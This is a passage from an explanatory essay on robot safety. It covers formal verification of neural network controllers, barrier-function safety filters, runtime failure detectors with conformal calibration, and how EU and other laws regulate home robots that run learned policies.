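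Faster computers alone may not solve the problem of size. Verifying neural networks is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. A computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but no known method quickly finds one, or rules one out, for every network, and nobody has proved that such a method cannot exist. For one set of questions in VNN-COMP, the designer turned logic puzzles into ReLU networks, each of which breaks its requirement exactly when its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore solve all puzzles of this kind quickly, and these puzzles are NP-complete too. Several tools nevertheless answered all 100 questions in the set, because a problem that is hard in general can have many easy cases.

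Verifiers can themselves contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample; α,β-CROWN did so once. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that broke a requirement on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. A robot's manufacturer should therefore have a second, independent program check any important proof. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require proofs in a form that such a program can check.

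Verifiers are becoming easier to build. Claude Code, an AI coding tool, largely built Vibecheck over two months. Vibecheck finished second with 3,108 answers, none of them wrong.

### From one output to a whole movement

A proof about one output does not cover a whole movement, because the network runs again each time the arm moves and the sensors take new measurements. To cover the whole movement, analysts calculate the *reachable set*, which contains all the states the system can get into from given starting states within a given time. If the arm touches the person in none of these states, it cannot touch the person within that time.

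An exact reachable set is usually too hard to calculate, so programs calculate a larger one that is certain to contain it. The excess can grow with every step. Suppose the robot's hand is 9 to 11 centimetres from a cup and covers half the remaining distance at each step:

x(n+1) = x(n) − 0.5 × x(n)

| Step | True distance (cm) | Distance according to interval bounds (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 11 | 9 to 11 |
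| 1 | 4.50 to 5.50 | 3.50 to 6.50 |
| 2 | 2.25 to 2.75 | 0.25 to 4.75 |
| 3 | 1.13 to 1.38 | −2.13 to 4.63 |

The true range halves at every step, but the calculated range becomes one and a half times as wide. After three steps, the hand is still more than a centimetre short of the cup, but the calculated range includes positions two centimetres past it. As in the small network, this happens because interval bounds treat the two x's in the formula as independent. Better programs keep track of how quantities depend on each other and split a wide set of starting states into smaller ones.

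Sasaki and colleagues compared four such programs on 12 simulated systems with small neural networks as controllers. These are some of the results for one program, CORA:

| System and requirement | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| A car keeps its distance for 5 seconds after the car ahead brakes | Proved | 3 seconds |
| A drone reaches the right height within 5 seconds and stays there | Proved | 33 seconds |
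| A mobile robot avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal in 6 seconds | Proved | 412 seconds |
| The same robot, with a controller trained to be easier to verify | Proved | 2 seconds |
| A spacecraft keeps to its speed limit for 40 seconds while docking | No answer | 95 seconds |

The spacecraft's simulated flights looked stable, but the calculated reachable set grew until it was useless. Training the mobile robot's second controller on whole sets of possible positions, instead of single positions, reduced the computing needed for the proof by a factor of about 180.

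The controllers in this table have between 100 and about 500 neurons. They receive positions and speeds as numbers, so they don't have to extract them from a picture.

### A controller that steers by camera

Proving something about a controller is much harder when it uses a camera, because someone has to define the set of pictures it may receive. A range of positions is easy to write down, such as "between one and two metres left of the centre line", but the set of pictures the camera could take from those positions cannot be described in this way.

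One way around this is to add a second network that generates the images. VNN-COMP includes a controller that uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft near the centre of a taxiway. Researchers trained a generative model to produce the image the camera would record, given the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. They then fed the model's output into the controller, joining the two into a single network. The combined network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs.

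Each question is whether the steering command always stays within a set margin of a simple linear formula. In 2026, nine tools answered all 60 questions, proving that the command stays within the margin in 59 and finding a counterexample in one. Where a proof exists, analysts can replace the network with the formula plus the margin, which makes the aircraft's reachable set much easier to calculate.

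The proof covers only pictures that the generative model can produce, so it doesn't apply to a wet taxiway reflecting the sun if the model never generates one. Even with such a model, verification often finds a counterexample instead of a proof. In a similar set of problems, one network generates a picture of a car at a given distance and another estimates the distance from the picture. The best tools proved that the estimate stays close enough in 8 of 21 cases and disproved it in 12.

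### Why a person is hard to define in pixels

The most useful statement to prove about a home robot would be something like "whenever a person is within a metre, the arm moves slowly". Speed and distance are numbers, but a camera does not measure whether something is a person. People differ in size and clothing, and they may sit in a wheelchair, lie under a blanket or show only a hand at the edge of the picture. No formula separates all pictures that contain a person from all those that do not. If developers use another neural network to recognise people, the proof depends on that network being right.

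Verifiers can prove something weaker, that a detector still finds an object in a particular picture after small changes to the pixels. Kaulen and colleagues include cases of this kind for a simplified version of YOLO, a well-known object detector, that reads pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. In 2025, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved 61 of the 72 cases. Each proof starts from a picture in which a human has already marked the object, and it doesn't cover the next picture, taken from another angle.

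Every proof therefore depends on a written requirement and on a model of the robot and its surroundings. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* describes the usual approach, in which engineers prove that the system behaves correctly as long as its inputs satisfy stated assumptions. For example, they may assume that nobody moves faster than 1.6 metres per second. Stated assumptions at least make clear what the proof leaves out, and the robot can check some of them while it works. If its sensors measure a child running at 3 metres per second, the proof no longer applies, and the robot can slow down.

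Engineers can also choose sensors that make the requirement easier to write. A laser scanner outputs distances as numbers, so engineers can require the robot to slow down whenever anything is within a metre, without having to define a person. The drawback is that the robot also slows down for objects such as chairs.

### Safety filters

Nobody can yet prove much about a whole VLA, but engineers can prove some properties of a *safety filter*, a much smaller program that sits between the policy and the motors and changes unsafe commands.

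Many filters use a *barrier function*, written h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number chosen by the engineers. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large and more slowly as it approaches zero. At zero, h may not fall any further.

Suppose a robot's gripper moves straight towards a person who is sitting still, and it must stay at least 0.3 metres away. Then h is the distance minus 0.3 metres. If the gripper moves at speed v, h falls at the same speed, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α set to 1 per second, the filter does the following:

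| Distance to the person | h | Speed the policy commands | Speed after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m | 1.0 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.5 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.1 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 m | 0.8 m/s | 0 m/s |

Even if the policy always moves as fast as the filter allows, h follows the curve

h(t) = h(0) × e^(−αt)

which gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it. The proof makes no assumption about the policy. It holds for a network of any size, and it remains valid after an update, as long as the update does not change the filter.

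It makes assumptions about the robot and the person. In this example, the arm can change its speed instantly. A real arm that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 16 centimetres to stop from 0.8 metres per second, so the engineers have to subtract both the braking distance and the largest possible error in the measured distance from h.

The filter also has to run often enough. Suppose it checks the command ten times a second and the engineers set α to 20 per second. When h is 10 centimetres, the filter allows the gripper to move at 2 metres per second. At that speed, the gripper moves 20 centimetres before the next check and ends up 10 centimetres past the limit. To prevent this, α multiplied by the time between checks must be no more than 1.

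The most difficult assumption is that the person keeps still. If the person approaches at speed w, the condition becomes

v ≤ αh − w

With α at 1 per second and a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the gripper must have stopped by the time the person is 1.9 metres away. After that, it has to back away, which is impossible if there is a wall behind it. No filter can keep a robot at a distance from someone who moves faster than the robot can retreat. Designers can instead require the robot to stop, or slow down enough for contact to be safe, before the person reaches it.

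For complicated robots, engineers may be unable to write down a suitable h. Researchers can instead train a small neural network to calculate it. They then use a verifier to check, for every state in a given range, that the network rates no unsafe state as safe and that the robot can never move from a safe state to an unsafe one. At VNN-COMP 2026, three tools answered all 12 questions of this kind, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. The networks had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and covered systems with two to six state variables. An arm with seven joints has at least 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so this approach does not yet cover whole robots.

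### Detecting that a policy is about to fail

A filter prevents only the harm that h describes. *Runtime failure detectors* address a wider range of failures by monitoring the policy while it works and raising an alarm when a run seems to be going wrong. They use different evidence:

- **Sentinel**, from Agia's dissertation, combines two detectors. One checks whether successive action chunks are consistent with each other. The other uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is making progress. Sentinel needs no examples of failure.
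- **SAFE** reads the policy's internal activity. It learns from both successful and failed runs, and it requires access to the inside of the model.
- **ActProbe**, by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), uses only the movements that the policy outputs and a description of the task. It also learns from both kinds of run.

ActProbe calculates two numbers for each new chunk. The first is the average squared difference between the new chunk and the part of the previous chunk that covers the same moments. Suppose the old chunk planned three movements of 10 millimetres to the right, and the new one plans 10, 4 and −8. The result is

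(0² + 6² + 18²) ÷ 3 = 120

If the new chunk had planned 10, 9 and 11 millimetres, the result would have been 0.7. A high value means that the policy keeps changing its plan. The second number measures the size of the movements in the chunk, because big corrections often come before a failure. A small network with about 24,000 parameters estimates the probability of failure from the history of both numbers. This takes about 3 milliseconds per chunk.

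Huang and colleagues compared the detectors in simulated household tasks. The table shows how well each detector distinguished failed runs from successful ones after a quarter of the run, on tasks absent from its training data. Each figure is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 50% is no better than guessing. SAFE has several versions, and the table includes the one they consider the strongest overall. They tested Sentinel's consistency check in a simplified form, without the vision-language model.

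| Policy | ActProbe | SAFE | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 71.4% | 58.9% | 65.2% |
| OpenVLA | 73.8% | 67.9% | not applicable |
| GR00T | 76.3% | 61.5% | 73.8% |
| π0.5 | 73.8% | 71.0% | 66.0% |

ActProbe was the best of the three for every policy here. On tasks in the training data, SAFE did better than ActProbe for OpenVLA and on one of the two task groups for π0.5. Huang and colleagues also report that ActProbe predicted failures on a real robot that picked up objects.

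These figures are better than guessing but still modest. We can make a rough estimate of what they mean in practice by assuming that the scores of failed and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width. If the alarm threshold is set so that 15% of successful runs trigger an alarm in the first quarter of the run, ActProbe would detect about 45% of failures by then, and SAFE about 31%. In a 40-second task, those warnings would come within ten seconds. But with ActProbe, a robot that does 20 tasks a day and fails at one would have almost three false alarms a day and a correct early warning only about every other day.

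ActProbe can also miss errors because it does not use the camera image. The robot that brought soup when asked for butter probably moved smoothly and followed a steady plan, so its movements alone would barely reveal the mistake. Sentinel's vision-language model may detect it, but takes longer to run. All three detectors could miss a smooth movement that brushes against someone's face if the robot then completes the task, because they detect signs of task failure, not danger.

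### Setting the alarm threshold

A lower threshold detects more failures but also causes more false alarms. Huang and colleagues set it by *conformal calibration*, which limits the share of successful runs that cause an alarm. The developers choose this share, ε (epsilon), and then follow three steps:

1. Collect n successful runs that the detector has not learned from, and note the highest score in each.
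2. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold.

With 99 successful runs and an ε of 15%, the threshold is the 85th-lowest score. If the next successful run takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 15% chance of being among the top 15 and causing a false alarm. This holds even if the scores don't follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

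Developers need more successful runs to set a lower limit on false alarms. For a robot that does 20 tasks a day, a limit of one false alarm a week requires at least 139. The limit holds only on average, over all the sets of calibration runs that the developers might have collected, so with a particular set of 99, the true false-alarm rate could easily be 10% or 20%.

Conformal calibration limits the rate of false alarms, but it does not guarantee that the detector finds any failures. A detector that produced random numbers would meet the same limit. The guarantee on false alarms also no longer applies when conditions change. If the camera slips and the policy becomes less steady, successful runs may score higher than before and cause more false alarms. The manufacturer could recalibrate the detector with successful runs from the owner's home, but someone has to confirm that those runs were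 successful.

### What a robot near a person should do after an alarm

The obvious response is to stop, but where the robot stops and what it is holding can make stopping dangerous.

| Situation | Danger of freezing | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Empty arm, nobody within reach | Very little | Stop and tell the owner |
| Arm carrying hot tea | Someone bumps into the cup or tries to take it | Keep the cup level and slowly put it on the nearest clear surface |
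| Person already holding the cup | The person pulls, the gripper holds on and the tea spills | Stop the arm, and let go once the person's grip is firm |
| Gripper pressing a hand against a table | The pressure continues | Back away gently from the point of contact |
| Humanoid in the middle of a step | It falls | Put the foot down, then stop |

The policy that caused the alarm should not carry out the response, since it may be the source of the problem. A simple separate program is more suitable and may be small enough to verify. It needs reliable information, such as the force on the gripper and whether the cup is full. Developers also have to test it by triggering alarms at many points in a task, because an alarm can come at any time.

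The response can depend on how strong the evidence is. A robot could have one threshold that 15% of successful runs exceed and a second that only 1% exceed. Exceeding the first would make the robot slow down, and exceeding the second would make it stop the task and ask the owner what to do. Most owners would probably accept three false alarms a day if each delayed the robot by ten seconds, or half a minute in total, but they would probably be less patient with three questions a day.

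No alarm of this kind is fast enough to prevent a blow. ActProbe, for example, produces a new score only when the policy outputs a new chunk. The speed limit and the presence sensor therefore have to work whether or not there is an alarm, and the detector must never be able to relax them.

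## What law and standards require before a robot is sold

European Union (EU) law sets aims, for example that a lost network connection must not create a hazardous situation, but rarely specifies which tests a manufacturer has to run. The manufacturer must show that the robot meets these aims, then sign a declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on the robot. For most machines, no outside body checks any of this before sale.

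Several laws cover a connected robot, and they start to apply at different times:

| Start date | Law |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | Security rules for radio equipment that connects to the internet |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report exploited security flaws |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: main duties |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in machines and other products |

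The older Machinery Directive remains in force until 19 January 2027 (Le Fil Robotique, *Robots humanoïdes*, 2026). IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists every change up to July 2026, and none postpones that date.

### Does a home robot count as machinery?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, has the most detailed rules on robots, but it may not apply to the cup-handing robot. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so a home robot with Wi-Fi is excluded if it counts as a household appliance, a term missing from the regulation's list of definitions. A robot vacuum presumably counts as one, but it is less clear whether an arm that hands over tea does. The same arm sold to a care home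 would probably count as machinery.

If the arm is an appliance, the Radio Equipment Directive still requires it to be safe for people. The General Product Safety Regulation also requires manufacturers of consumer products to consider cybersecurity and learning functions, but in much less detail than the Machinery Regulation. A care worker could therefore have more specific legal protection against the arm than a child at home. A cautious manufacturer would design for the Machinery Regulation in either case.

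### What the Machinery Regulation requires

Many of its requirements address dangers from earlier sections:

| Requirement | Example for the cup-handing robot |
|---|---|
| Connecting another device must not lead to a hazardous situation | A stranger's phone must not be able to start the arm over Bluetooth |
| The controls must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders | An intruder must not be able to raise the speed limit |
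| A network failure must not make the robot drop what it is holding | The gripper must not open above someone's lap when the router fails |
| A self-evolving control system must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | The arm must not reach into the cot beside the table |
| The machine must collect evidence of changes to its software | A log shows that somebody has replaced the safety program |

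Some of the rules fit humanoids badly. After a normal stop, the machine has to cut the power to its motors, which makes a humanoid fall. The regulation allows a machine to keep its motors powered while stopped if the operation requires it and the machine monitors the stop. An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", but a falling robot creates additional risks. Where current technology cannot meet one of the regulation's aims, the manufacturer has to get as close to it as possible.

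The manufacturer must also estimate each risk from the severity of the injury and its probability. This is the closest the general safety requirements come to requiring a failure rate. They set no maximum failure rate for a learned policy, no minimum number of trials and no method of searching for failures. One manufacturer could base its estimate on 20 successful handovers and another on 3,000, although 20 are much weaker evidence. An authority can request the documents behind the estimate only if it has a reason.

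### When an outside body has to check the robot

The regulation requires outside assessment for six categories of product. According to a summary by the European Parliament, one category is safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Another is machines with a built-in system of this kind, but the outside body has to assess only that system.

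Suppose a VLA controls a robot's arm, while a laser scanner and a conventional program limit the arm's speed near people. Because the VLA performs no safety function, the manufacturer can normally assess the robot without an outside body. If a neural network that recognises people in camera images sets the speed limit instead, the manufacturer may need an outside body to examine that network, though not the VLA.

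This gives manufacturers a good reason to keep learned software out of safety functions. But it also means that nobody outside the company has to examine the policy before sale, even if it is brittle.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" either. A network that stops learning before release arguably does not evolve, and a manufacturer could use that argument to avoid the outside assessment. The European Commission plans to publish a guide to the regulation in the fourth quarter of 2026, and IBF Solutions reports that draft chapters dated October are available.

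### What happened to the AI Act's rules for machines

The AI Act sets stricter requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including testing against measures and probability thresholds defined in advance. This testing comes closer to providing evidence about a failure rate than anything in the Machinery Regulation, but the developer chooses the thresholds, and they only have to suit the system's purpose.

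In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the direct scope of these requirements. The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Radio equipment stays under the AI Act, whose high-risk requirements for products start on the same day. A home robot that counts as an appliance could therefore come directly under the AI Act if the law on radio equipment requires an outside assessment of it.

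According to a UK government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), AI in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine belongs to a category for which the Machinery Regulation provides outside assessment. This includes categories where manufacturers can avoid the assessment by following certain standards. The government expects relatively few machines to qualify at present, so the high-risk rules may affect few robots at first.

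It's unclear how the first condition applies to a VLA. The new definition of a safety component includes any component whose malfunction endangers people, which could describe a VLA that makes a robot's arm hit someone. Under the Omnibus, however, functions intended only for automation or convenience are not safety functions. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on classifying such systems, which clarify existing obligations without creating new ones (Ahmadi and Haas, 2026). Whether the first condition is met hardly matters for the robot with the laser scanner, because its category fails the second.

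### Security duties

The rules for radio equipment already require internet-connected products to avoid harming the network and to protect personal data. These rules would have been relevant to the robot vacuums whose camera feeds strangers could watch, but they don't cover how a robot's learned software moves its arm.

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act bars manufacturers from releasing a product with known exploitable flaws. It also requires them to test the product's security regularly and fix flaws throughout a stated support period. The Act therefore requires manufacturers to search for security failures, but not for other failures, such as a policy dropping cups when the camera tilts.

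NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

If the reporting duty had existed earlier, it probably would not have covered most of the robot flaws described above, because researchers found them and nobody showed that criminals were using them. Manufacturers can report such flaws voluntarily. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the reporting duty applies no matter how long ago a product went on sale and continues after the manufacturer stops supporting it. The duty to fix flaws ends with the support period, so a manufacturer might have to report an attack on an old humanoid without having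 to fix the flaw behind it.

### What standards add

Standards are voluntary, but EU law can give them legal weight. If the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a *presumption of conformity*. A manufacturer can use another method but has to show that the product meets those requirements. An ISO number alone does not create this presumption.

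The main standards leave gaps around the example robot:

- **ISO 10218:2025** covers industrial robots. It now includes security requirements for cases where an intrusion could affect safety, but it excludes consumer products.
- **ISO 13482** covers personal care robots and is a closer match. It dates from 2014, before VLAs existed, and ISO has been working on a revision for service robots more generally.
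- **ETSI EN 303 645** covers the security of connected consumer devices. It rules out shared default passwords, for example, but not unsafe movements.

For humanoids and other legged robots, Le Fil Robotique cites a review of five planned ISO texts, none of which had come out by September 2026. For AI in machinery, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act until machinery has its own. Where no suitable standard exists, the manufacturer must still assess the risks. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, advises considering current scientific knowledge to avoid liability. By that reasoning, a manufacturer that ignored published evidence about tilted cameras could struggle to defend that decision in court.

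### Whether an update requires new tests

The Machinery Regulation treats anyone who makes a "substantial modification" as a new manufacturer, who has to assess the machine again. For a software change to count, three things must be true:

1. The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
2. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
3. It makes new protective devices or measures to keep the machine stable or strong necessary.

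A new policy that the vendor planned and sent out does not meet the first condition, even if it makes the robot drop twice as many cups. A care company that installs its own policy could become the legal manufacturer, but an owner who does the same at home does not.

The vendor must still ensure that robots it builds after the update meet the requirements, and it must correct or recall robots already sold if it has reason to believe that they do not. The machine must also keep a record of safety software versions for five years after each upload. But none of these rules requires the vendor to repeat a particular test before sending out a new policy. This is a serious weakness, because a vendor that does not retest may never have reason to believe that anything is wrong.

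Liability law may fill part of the gap, but only after someone has been hurt. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and can make manufacturers pay for injuries caused by a defective update.

### The United Kingdom, the United States and China

Northern Ireland applies the EU's Machinery Regulation. Great Britain keeps its own regulations from 2008 but accepts machines that meet EU requirements. The government plans to align the British rules with the Machinery Regulation and is also considering AI requirements. Since April 2024, a separate UK law on connected consumer products has banned universal default passwords. It also requires manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and say how long they will provide security updates. The password ban would have covered a fault like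 the one in the Hookii lawnmowers, but the law does not address a learned policy's failure rate or retesting.

The United States has no general equivalent of the CE mark. A company can usually sell a consumer robot without showing the government any test results, though it must report dangerous defects. Injured people can sue, which gives manufacturers a reason to test but leaves the amount of testing up to them. At work, OSHA can act against employers who expose staff to recognised serious hazards. UL 3300, a voluntary safety standard, covers service and consumer robots, and a retailer or insurer may require it even where the law does not.

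China's national standards are either mandatory, marked GB, or recommended, marked GB/T. The planned standard for driverless cars would be mandatory. The industry ministry has set up a committee to develop standards for humanoid robots. These would bind manufacturers only if China made them mandatory or another law required compliance.

### Too loose or too burdensome?

Trade unions think the EU has loosened its rules too far. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person, with no record of why. They fear that the Commission will weaken the AI Act's safeguards when it moves them into machinery law, and they argue that standards cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

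The second point is right, but the example overstates the gap. The Machinery Regulation will require self-evolving systems to record data about their safety decisions and keep it for one year. The better objection is that these records exist only to prove conformity to an authority that asks for them, so the driver or a safety representative may never see them. The AI Act's requirements for such products had not started to apply either when the Omnibus delayed them, so the delay removed no existing protection. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational-risk body, also concludes that the aim was to reorganise the obligations and that the result depends on what the Commission writes.

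Manufacturers complain more about overlap and timing. In January 2026, industry groups signed CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions*, asking for more time to meet the Machinery Regulation's security requirements. Those requirements start almost eleven months before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, so a company may have to prepare for two sets of security rules in one year. In *Machinery sector only industry excluded from transition period in Omnibus IV*, FEM objects that other industries would get two years to switch to electronic declarations of conformity, while machinery makers would get none.

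These complaints about paperwork and dates are reasonable, but they are not evidence that the safety requirements themselves are too strict. Engineers also have reasons not to want a long delay. In *Wenn KI die Fabrik öffnet*, Ciupek (2026) reports that experts warn AI is bringing new cloud connections into factories whose control systems still have old security gaps.

Neither side's main demand would fix the problem with updates, but the Commission could fix it in the requirements it must write by 2028. For example, it could make manufacturers repeat a specified set of tests whenever they change a policy that moves a robot near people. It would also have to extend those requirements beyond safety components to cover the cup-handing robot.
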